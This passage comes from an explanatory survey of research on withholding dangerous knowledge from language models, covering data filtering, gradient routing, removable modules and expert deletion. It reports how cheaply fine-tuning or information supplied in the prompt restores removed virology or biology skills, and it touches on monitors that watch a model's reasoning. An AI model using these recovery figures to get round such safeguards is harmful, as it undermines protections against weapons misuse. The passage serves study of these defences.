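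Mislabelled text is the main practical weakness of filtering. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered less and less. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, so that the filter catches nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective.

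### Filtering in larger models

The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same in a very different kind of model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations will affect a protein. Developers usually release the models' weights, and some already leave viral data out of training to limit misuse.

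The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Removing viral proteins made models of every size worse at filling them in, and the gap widened as the models grew. The researchers also measured how well the models' rankings of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way.

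The filtered models improved at viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. At the smaller sizes, even the unfiltered models judged mutations so poorly that the filter made no significant difference. A developer who tests a filter on a small model may therefore underestimate its effect on a large one.

Maiwald and colleagues also varied how much they removed. The broadest filter took out all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest took out only proteins from viruses that infect people. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to predictions for viral proteins. It hardly changed predictions for other proteins. Few domains in ordinary text are likely to be removable with so little effect on other subjects, because models also learn immunology,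 laboratory methods and plain English from documents about viruses.

Each model was trained only once, and for fewer steps than the original models of this design. The effect of the filter was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have increased it.

### The cost of putting the domain back

Filtering makes a model harder to tamper with than unlearning or circuit breakers do, but estimates of how much harder vary. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on text about the withheld subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but taught the filtered models nothing about the withheld biology.

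Among the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, the one trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as one treated with RMU, while the one trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because that experiment tracked scores on a narrower set of questions, while Rathi and Radford measured full recovery on a broad subject.

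All these amounts are small in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues restored their filtered models' performance on viral proteins with at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what they had used for pretraining. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The restored model was slightly worse at other proteins, but it lost far less there than it had regained on viral ones. The cost rose with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding about the share of pretraining needed. Scale AI and several research partners had earlier reported that knowledge left out of a biological model's training data may persist in the model and be recoverable with common techniques.

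Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, treating 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance* describes 305 million tokens as the amount its models withstood, so full recovery might cost somewhat more. But its team doesn't consider that a large amount, pointing out that anyone with the skill and equipment for a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more for very little money.

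Neither price includes finding and preparing the text. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this could become the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. WMDP is a deliberately mild substitute for truly dangerous material, which should be harder to collect. But the difficulty depends on the domain, and most of the relevant protein data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may have to control access to the models or to the data as well.

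Filtering therefore protects well against someone who downloads a model and only asks it questions. It won't stop someone who knows how to fine-tune a model, has suitable text and can spend a hundred dollars.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

Some users can get around a filter without changing the weights, by putting the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 abstracts of papers on the withheld subjects, using Claude to write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert would know the answer already, while anyone else would find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They had never learned the subject, but they could read and knew enough general biology to understand the passage.

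Circuit breakers worked better than filtering when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breakers still answered poorly, because the subject itself triggered the scrambling. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model therefore gave protection that neither method gave alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

This matters more as models search the web for themselves. The team argues that if a search turns up the dangerous information, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. That holds for single facts like the ones in their test, but it is less convincing when the hard part is finding many documents and combining them, which current models are good at. The team also points out that, because a filtered model can still use documents, a company could keep the sensitive material in a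 separate database and connect the model to it only for users it trusts.

### Whether filtering is worth its cost

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering training data to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that filtering is very attractive, because a company needn't worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if the model knows too little to help. But when Anthropic filtered out only information directly related to such weapons, the effect on the models' abilities was fairly small. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that a filter strong enough to make the models truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that they would be much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the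 added safety would be worth that.

Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering out such data too, but this didn't give it enough assurance. It preferred its classifiers, which it can adapt to new threats and update against new jailbreaks. Wei did not rule out filtering out subjects with few legitimate uses, or papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

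A researcher who had worked on EleutherAI's filtering experiments replied that the post left out most of what a reader would need to judge it, including how careful the filter was, how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones on related subjects. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Other critics wondered why the company had become less positive since its 2025 study. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than these critics thought, because the 33% reduction Chen and colleagues reported was a drop of only three points, which fits Wei's description of a small effect.

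On the harm to legitimate science, the researcher answered that EleutherAI's filter had brought a model's WMDP score close to chance without a notable loss in school and college biology, and that replacing the flagged documents with general biology had prevented most of the damage. The published scores support this only in part. The models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately, but about ten points above it on the multiple-choice version. Textbook questions also don't test whether a model can help a working biologist, the ability Wei worried about losing. No published experiment has measured that loss in a model good enough to be useful in a laboratory.

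More precise filters could reduce the loss. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford, half of what the document filter discarded was not medical, and a token filter would have kept most of it. But a token filter has to identify which tokens are harmful, and a virologist who studies vaccines uses much the same vocabulary as one who intends harm. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which the developer of a frontier model cannot do. They also warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

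Wei's point about tools led to the further argument that even a perfect filter leaves the information within reach of a model that can search the web. The developer then needs either a model that won't look it up or a monitor that stops the model from doing so, and may not need the filter once it has either. Rathi and Radford reply that a model without the knowledge has to look things up and work through them at length in its written reasoning, which gives a monitor much more to notice than a short answer from memory would. So if the developer runs a monitor, the filter would make this reasoning easier to detect.

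The loss to science also matters less if some scientists can use a model that has learned the withheld material. The researcher from EleutherAI's project suggested training a model on filtered data for nearly everyone, then training a copy on the withheld material for registered biologists. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal and think the developer could add the material back at a reasonable cost, without restarting pretraining. Anthropic achieves much the same result by letting vetted users access the same model without some of the classifiers, which is simpler for a company that never releases its weights. When its biology classifier proved too strict, Anthropic was able to replace it within about two months. Correcting a pretraining filter that had removed too much would require more training on the missing material.

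Wei's case is therefore fairly strong for closed models, even though Anthropic hasn't published the experiments behind it. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose developers have few other safeguards. Moonshot, for example, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. A filter that costs $50 to undo is still better for such a developer than a refusal that ten examples can remove.

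## Confining a domain to parts that can be taken out

A developer who filters virology out of the training data gets a model that can't help virologists, and has to train a second model for them. Gradient routing is meant to produce both models from one training run. The developer trains on all the data but reserves a small group of weights for virology, and virology texts mainly change those weights. Deleting them before release should remove the model's knowledge of virology and leave the rest of the model intact.

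The gradient is the list of adjustments that training calculates for a model's weights after each batch. Ordinary training applies the whole list, while gradient routing applies only part of it, depending on the subject of the batch. Alex Cloud and others proposed the technique in 2024. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic to develop it into gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), published in July 2026.

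### One training batch and one deployment

Every layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons that seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a much smaller block, called a module, for each restricted domain. The layer then turns its input *x* into *E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*), where *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

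When a training batch consists of virology papers, the virology module is on, the other modules are off, and the model predicts each token with the core and the virology module together. Training always updates the virology module on these batches. In the main experiments, it also updated the rest of the model on about half of them, chosen at random. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen. A batch of general text always updates the core. On one in five of these general batches, a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core learns to work both with and without a module.

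The share of virology batches allowed to change the core determines how strong the separation is. Roland and colleagues varied this share in a small model trained on children's stories, with story topics as the domains. Letting more topic batches change the core made the model better at both the kept topics and the removed ones. As the share went from none to all, the compute ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 for kept ones.

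The developer chooses which modules to run in each deployment. A public chatbot would use the core alone, while a vetted biosecurity laboratory would get the core and the virology module but not the cybersecurity module. Four modules allow 16 combinations. A module can also run at partial strength. When Roland and colleagues raised one module's strength from zero to full, the model's ability in that domain rose steadily and its general performance stayed the same.

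### GRAM against filtering and unlearning

To calculate the compute ratio, Roland and colleagues fit a curve *L*(*s*) to the ordinary model's loss on a domain after *s* training steps. The ratio is *L*⁻¹(*ℓ*) / *L*⁻¹(*ℓ*₀), where *ℓ* is the treated model's loss, *ℓ*₀ is the ordinary model's final loss, and *L*⁻¹ converts a loss into a number of steps. If the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps and reached the treated model's virology loss at step 8,000, the ratio is 0.4.

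The table gives average ratios for the story model. For the LoRA adapters, the researchers first trained a model without any of the topics, then trained a separate small set of extra weights on each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as random as possible.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
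|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results came very close to those of filtering, which needed five separate training runs to produce the same five models. GRAM's effect also showed in what the model wrote. One story opened with a character waking to a strange whirring sound outside. The model continued with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

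The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. GRAM and the adapters again performed about as well as filtering did on general text, kept domains and removed domains, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. GRAM did better than the adapters when several domains were on at once. Adding all four adapters together made the model worse at everything, whereas GRAM's virology performance held up with all four modules on, even though it was never trained with that combination.

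The fine-tuning test was mild, using half a million tokens, or 1.3% of a removed domain's text in the training data. *Deep Ignorance* attacked its models with about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as that of a limited adversary and expect a larger budget to restore part of the capability even in a filtered model. Their results are good evidence that GRAM matches filtering against a weak attacker, but they don't show how well either would resist a determined one.

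Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for the larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the ratio for removed domains fell as the models grew. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a large one goes on to learn things it can get only from the domain's own text. They also note that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones.

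Larger models also recovered less under fine-tuning, partly because the test gave the attacker the same half a million tokens at every model size. That equalled about a fifth of a domain's training text for the smallest model and about a five-hundredth for the largest. The researchers also trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

### When some of the data has no label

Every text in these experiments had a correct label, which no developer can expect of web data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had already worked on this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using a method called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a few of the model's neurons and attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) for the unwanted domain. Texts that clearly belong to the domain change only the reserved weights. Texts that clearly don't belong train the model with the reserved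 weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Texts that may or may not belong train the whole model in the normal way.

Unlabelled domain texts mostly don't spread the domain through the whole model. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, further text of the same kind changes them much more than other text does, even when nothing forces it to. Researchers call this absorption.

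Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the rest of a model. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the part meant to hold the Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, had no label. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones, although even the largest was tiny.

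Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage for GRAM after removing half the labels. The compute ratio for the removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, though general performance was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96 against 0.99). In both experiments, labels were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, and absorption may work less well on those.

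SGTM's test on English Wikipedia was more realistic. The model had 254 million weights, and the labels gave only the main topic of each article, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry still contained plenty of biology. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. Higher figures mean worse performance, which is the goal for biology but not for other subjects.

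| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because the computation freed by filtering went to training on more general text. SGTM made the model worse on those subjects, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation. At a frontier developer, that much computation is worth a lot of money. But SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of biology for both SGTM and the strict filter, and 13 million for RMU.

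SGTM had another drawback for anyone who wanted to offer some users an expert version of the model and others a version without the biology. The expert version, which was the model before deletion, had learned biology only about as well as an ordinary model would with 15% of the training. Biology texts could change only the few weights reserved for them. Letting those texts also change some of the shared weights made the expert version much better, and deletion still removed most of the biology.

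### Removing single sources

Copyright and privacy claims usually concern one book or one article, and a developer can't build a module for each of millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) therefore let documents share a pool of neurons. Each layer of their billion-weight Wikipedia model contains 500 neurons that are always on and 8,000 called sinks. Each of about six million articles switches on its own random selection of 100 sinks. To remove an article, the developer stops using its selection.

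These models, which the researchers call NULLs, need no rule to block updates. Suppose only one article gives the year in which a village church opened. The shared neurons are active for every article, so updates from millions of other articles keep disturbing what those neurons learn about the church. The article's own sinks face much less interference and learn the year first. Once the sinks can predict the year, training no longer pushes the shared neurons to learn it too.

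Switching off an article's sinks removed most of the facts that appeared only there. It preserved facts that other articles also contained, and some that the model could infer, much as retraining without the article did. Ghosal and colleagues also treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source off, the model performed no better on the books than a model never trained on them, and it relearned them no faster. Fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning of the same books within ten steps. The model with sinks averaged 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for a standard model.

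A method that preserves whatever several sources share is poorly suited to removing a dangerous domain such as virology, because the important facts appear in many papers. A developer would have to define all virology texts as a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues tested only removal requests that matched the sources they had defined in advance, and they leave other requests as an open problem.

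### Moving knowledge within a finished model

GRAM, SGTM and NULLs all require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a domain in models that had already learned it. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each layer, and the router picks eight for each token.

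To remove biology, Jin and colleagues count how much more often the router picks each expert for biology than for general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference and weaken the originals. Then they train the enlarged model on both kinds of text. Both can change the router, but biology can otherwise change only the copies, and general text only the original experts, with the copies turned off. Extra penalties train the router to send biology to the copies and everything else to the original experts. Finally, the researchers delete the copies.

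Deleting experts lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, which leaves about two thirds of its margin over guessing. A round of RMU on the remaining experts lowered the score to 32.4%. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8%, so the same model could still serve authorised users.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with no life science. A model treated only with RMU rebounded from 44.1% to 78.3%, while the REX model ended at 42.8%. To get that second result, they put the deleted experts back before fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards, so that the experts could absorb any biology that returned. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. When they fine-tuned the public version directly, it reached 63.0%, almost exactly its score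 before the RMU step. The same happened with a second model, Intern-S2. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU but left the effect of the deletion in place. An attacker would fine-tune on biology texts and presumably recover more.

REX also removed a good deal of harmless knowledge. The table gives MMLU scores before and after removal. The related subjects are ten biology and health subjects in the first three rows and four computer science subjects in the others.

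| Domain removed | Model | Related subjects | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% |
| Biology | Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Cybersecurity | Qwen3.5 | 81.8% → 58.5% | 82.5% → 81.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Intern-S2 | 87.4% → 72.1% | 85.0% → 84.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Gemma 4 | 69.7% → 47.3% | 74.5% → 72.7% |

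The biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam but accounted for 57–75% of the loss. For cybersecurity, the related subjects make up 3% of the questions but accounted for 27–46% of the loss. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that REX removes knowledge, because RMU alone suppressed Intern-S2's answers on WMDP but left it with 85.8% on the biology and health subjects. The loss also means the public version would be a noticeably worse biology tutor.

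### Why developers want a switch, and what stands in the way

Companies already give different users different capabilities, either by putting classifiers around the full model or by offering some users a weaker one. With modules, a public user who got past every classifier would reach a model with the domain's module removed. The developer would still need only one training run, whereas sixteen filtered models would need sixteen, and the developer would have to keep each model running even if few people used it. A company that publishes its weights could delete the modules first and keep the full version for vetted customers.

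When Anthropic presented GRAM in July 2026, it had not used the method in any production model and was not sure it ever would. Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a frontier developer's training system would take significant effort. They also don't know whether the separation would survive post-training, which could put some of the modules' knowledge into the core. The REX results are mildly encouraging on this point, since deleting the experts after fine-tuning still lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by almost 39 points.

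Knowledge that belongs to more than one domain is harder to confine. Immunology papers explain how viruses enter cells, so a core that learns from them also learns some virology. If the developer sends them to the virology module instead, the public model gets worse at immunology. A developer who filters data faces the same choice, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate domains that overlap this much. Like filtering, GRAM had trouble with stories about deadlines, where its compute ratio was still 0.61 after the researchers deleted the module. None of these experiments tested whether a strong model could work out a removed domain by reasoning.

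## How much of a withheld skill the rest of training supplies

Filters and removable modules both had trouble keeping out stories about deadlines, which a model can largely learn to write from other stories. Such methods keep out less of a domain the more of it the rest of the training data teaches. In November 2026, Marosi and Antal published measurements of how much the rest of the data teaches. They trained models on chess, the board game Othello, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and web text, while withholding particular skills.

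### Withholding replies to check

Marosi and Antal's main example was check in chess. A chess model learns to predict each next move in a game written as a list of moves. In about 7% of positions, the side to move is in check. For a chosen share of these positions, they used the loss masking that Rathi and Radford had applied to medical tokens, so the model read the replies to check but was not trained to predict them.

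A model's score is the probability it gave to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gave to legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack. A low score can mean that the model lacked the examples or that it hadn't trained for long. They therefore compared models at equal background loss, meaning that the models predicted moves in all other positions equally well.

Masking 90% of the replies delayed the skill in models with 9.7 million weights, which reached a score of 70% only after their background loss had fallen by a further 0.40. Masking the same number of random positions caused no delay. The delay was about the same in models 300 times larger, so Marosi and Antal could use small models to predict how withholding would affect large ones. They also tried discarding whole games that contained a check, as a real filter would. When both methods left the same share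 of replies, discarding games caused 78–87% as much delay as masking.

### A formula for partial withholding

Marosi and Antal describe the effect in terms of odds. Here the odds are the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king attacked, so a score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. At a given background loss, their formula is:

odds with a share *f* of the examples = odds when fully taught × (*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

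The number *τ* measures how much the rest of the training data supports the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. If *τ* is 0.01, the rest of the data contributes about as much as 1% of those examples would.

The formula follows if we assume that the model predicts moves in any position from similar training positions, some with a check and some without. The examples with a check teach only legal replies, while the others teach a mixture that includes moves that would now leave the king attacked. Keeping more of the check examples therefore strengthens the prediction of legal replies in proportion to *f*, without adding any support for illegal moves.

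Suppose the fully taught odds are 49 to 1 and *τ* is 0.0145, about what Marosi and Antal measured in small, well-trained chess models. With none of the examples, the odds are 49 × 0.0145 / 1.0145, or about 0.70, for a score of 41%. With a tenth of them, the odds are 49 × 0.1145 / 1.0145, or about 5.5, for a score of 85%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the rest of the data gave no support.

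| Share of examples kept | Score with *τ* = 0.0145 | Score with *τ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 85% | 83% |
| 1% | 54% | 33% |
| 0% | 41% | 0% |

A filter that misses a tenth of the examples leaves most of the skill in place, whether or not the rest of training also contributes to it. That contribution matters when the filter is nearly perfect, because it then determines how low the model's score can fall.

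In the chess models, *τ* fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 to 0.0145 at 1.85. Models without the examples improved over that range, but fully taught models improved much faster, so the gap widened. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has a larger effect on larger models.

The formula applies to each position separately. The score over many positions changes less, because a shift in the odds hardly affects positions where the model is already almost certain. Marosi and Antal therefore shifted the odds in every position and combined the results. They needed only two models, one taught with all the examples and one with none, to predict how models taught with other shares would do. For chess, the predicted odds were typically within 4% of the true ones in the smallest models they tested, and within 9% in models with 64 million weights. For the capitals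 of countries, in a web-text model with 7 billion weights, the predictions were off by about 15%.

The same method did worse on six other skills. The predicted odds were typically off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 for five of them, and by a factor of 5.5 for closing nested brackets. Marosi and Antal could describe these skills much better by fitting the formula's parameters to partly taught models, but then the formula no longer predicts anything from the two extremes alone. Even in chess, the predictions got worse when they gave each position its own level of support instead of one value for all, so the single *τ* is probably best seen as a useful average.

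### What the never-taught chess models knew

Masked replies still appear in a model's input, so the model might have learned something from how the games continued. Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models only on games without any checks, about 9% of the total. They gave these models the first check of a new game and, ignoring illegal moves, recorded the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability. This reply matched the human player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully taught models and 29% for a random legal reply.

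Another test used pairs of positions with the same two moves available. In one position only the first move got the king out of check, and in the other only the second did. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move in both positions, so it could never get both right. The smallest model trained without checks got both right in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for fully taught models.

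The ranking results make the never-taught models look better than they were in play. The largest of them put only 52% of its probability on legal replies, compared with 90% for a fully taught model. In chess, a short program can remove the illegal moves and leave the user with a good ranking of the rest. A user who has no easy way to recognise wrong answers would benefit much less.

Much of the support came from closely related positions. When Marosi and Antal also masked positions where the king was not in check but an otherwise normal move would expose it, *τ* fell by 63%. Masking random groups of positions lowered it by 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the number masked. A developer can therefore reduce the support by also withholding material closely related to the domain, but this makes the model worse at that material.

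The rest of the data contributed almost nothing to other skills. In the notation for molecules, a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never been trained to write these closing digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.04%. Knowledge of viral proteins seems to fall in between. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld proteins from only some families of viruses, their protein models got worse mainly at those families, so the remaining families did not make up for the missing ones. But further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed between a third and two thirds of their largest model's gap in judging viral mutations, depending on the test.

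### What it costs to regain a skill

A model can show no sign of a skill and still be very close to acquiring it. After two training steps with the ring-closing examples restored, the molecule model gave the correct digit a probability of 36%.

The chess models that had progressed furthest learned to put 60% of their probability on legal replies with 0.10–0.78% of the tokens needed when training from scratch. Counting 50 preparatory steps, which contained no replies to check, raises that share to 3.1–7.5%.

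In a chess model with 64 million weights, the first eight training steps cut the probability of moves that ignored a check from 48% to 14%, but hardly changed how the model ranked the legal replies. The model seems to have learned that it had to answer a check, when it could already tell good replies from bad ones. The gains could also be narrow. Training on replies to knight checks, which no piece can block, made another model much better at knight checks but no better at positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

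Marosi and Antal tested whether a well-trained model learns any new rule quickly. They scrambled the skill by replacing each reply to check with a different move according to a fixed code. Models trained from scratch learned the real and scrambled rules equally fast. Never-taught models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. In one small model, the real rule took 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch and the scrambled rule about 10%. General skill at learning therefore explains part of the saving in tokens, but a large part is specific to chess as people play it.

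The number of tokens a never-taught model needed to reach the target level also depended on how far the model had progressed. Marosi and Antal measured progress by how well a fully taught model would do at the same background loss. If the fully taught model would only just reach the target level, the never-taught model needed roughly 24–38% of the tokens required from scratch. Each time further progress multiplied the fully taught model's odds by 2.7, the number of tokens needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold for molecules.

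This measure was a much better predictor than the model's own score of how much training it would take to teach the withheld skill. Among models that still did very badly at the skill, the measure ranked 85% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% for the score, which is barely better than chance. A developer who finds that a filtered model lacks a skill has therefore learned little about how quickly someone else could teach the model that skill.

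The web-text models with 7 billion weights followed the same pattern. Marosi and Antal stopped them from training on the capitals of countries, then restored the examples at six points in training. Two models reached the target from the last point with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed from scratch. Neither had reached it from any of the three earliest points after more than 35% of those tokens.

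They also filtered a whole domain, the programming language Rust, from the training data of a model of that size, removing about 97% of it. The filtered model correctly predicted 52% of the tokens that require knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They then restored the Rust documents and trained the filtered model on ordinary mixed text. It closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. To close nine tenths of the gap, it needed 13% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach that level.

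The 2.1% overstates the saving, because the filter let through about 259,000 tokens of Rust. If we count those, the filtered model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. The ability to write working code also returned later than the ability to predict it. On 212 programming tasks, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. The filtered model closed three quarters of the prediction gap within 40 million tokens, but after 126 million only 20% of its attempts compiled. After 500 million, 37% compiled, close to the unfiltered model's 41%.

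This was a single run, and both models were weak programmers. They had trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, and the unfiltered one passed the hidden tests in about 7% of its attempts. To catch up, the filtered model had to match a model that had trained on about 9 million tokens of Rust. The target in *Deep Ignorance* was much harder, because its unfiltered model had trained on more than a hundred times as much text overall. This difference may help explain why the filtered models in that study stayed behind so much longer.

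### Never-taught models and unlearned ones

Marosi and Antal measured how much hidden knowledge helps a model relearn a skill, beyond the help it gets from related knowledge. They compared chess models that had never been taught to answer checks with models that had learned to and then lost the skill, either through gradient ascent or a method like RMU, or through further training without the examples. Starting from the same score, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target. Never-taught molecule models needed 4 to 11 times as many. For grammatical agreement in web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, but there the removal methods had left models with more of the skill than the never-taught models had.

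Hidden and related knowledge both speed up relearning. Related knowledge alone let never-taught chess models learn the skill with a few percent of the usual training or less, and models that had once had the skill kept some additional knowledge of it. The clearest sign of this hidden knowledge came when Marosi and Antal resumed training with no replies to check in the data. Models treated with gradient ascent recovered to scores of 81–91% within 12 steps, while never-taught models' scores moved by less than three points.

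Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering's advantage over the unlearning method RMU grows with model size. As their models grew, the share of pretraining needed to undo RMU fell faster than the share needed to undo filtering. But a filter loses part of its advantage if it lets some of the targeted data through. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much retraining as models that had trained on none.

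Developers may be able to make a skill harder to learn than it would be for a model that was never taught it. *DETER* (2026) describes models whose pretraining used some medical documents to suppress medical ability, instead of leaving all of them out. These models needed substantially more medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model than models pretrained with medical documents or tokens filtered out did, and their general performance changed little. The method's advantage over token filtering was much larger in models with 521 million weights than in smaller ones.

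### Whether recovery gets cheaper with scale

If general progress reduces the training needed to learn a withheld skill, filters should become easier to undo as models improve. The published evidence on this appears to conflict. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to regain skill in medicine, while in the protein study larger models needed a larger share to regain skill with viral proteins.

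Part of the conflict arises because the two studies set the amount of pretraining differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers usually do to get the best result from a given amount of computation, so the share could fall even if the number of tokens needed for recovery rose. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model about 315 billion tokens, so any rise in the number needed for recovery also raised the share.

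The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models did improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, but the filter had also left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this wider gap outweighed the faster improvement. The increase in tokens is clear between 150 and 650 million weights, where the computation needed grew at least ninefold, about twice what the increase in model size explains. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the measurements for filling in hidden letters are compatible with no increase in tokens.

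Both studies count a model as recovered when it matches an unfiltered model of the same size, a target that rises as models grow. Marosi and Antal mostly measured recovery against a fixed level of skill, which is closer to what matters for misuse because someone who wants help with a particular task only needs a model good enough for it. By this measure, recovery did take fewer tokens as models progressed, although larger models need more compute to process each token.

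Their evidence for whole domains is less clear. They trained twelve models with 20 to 300 million weights without astronomy, Rust or Chinese, and then restored the missing documents. Eleven closed half of the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the domain tokens that training from scratch would need, and this share showed no trend with model size. It seems reasonable to expect more capable models to need less training to regain a fixed level of skill, but nobody has shown this for a broad domain in a model near the frontier.

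### Kimi K3.1 Pro

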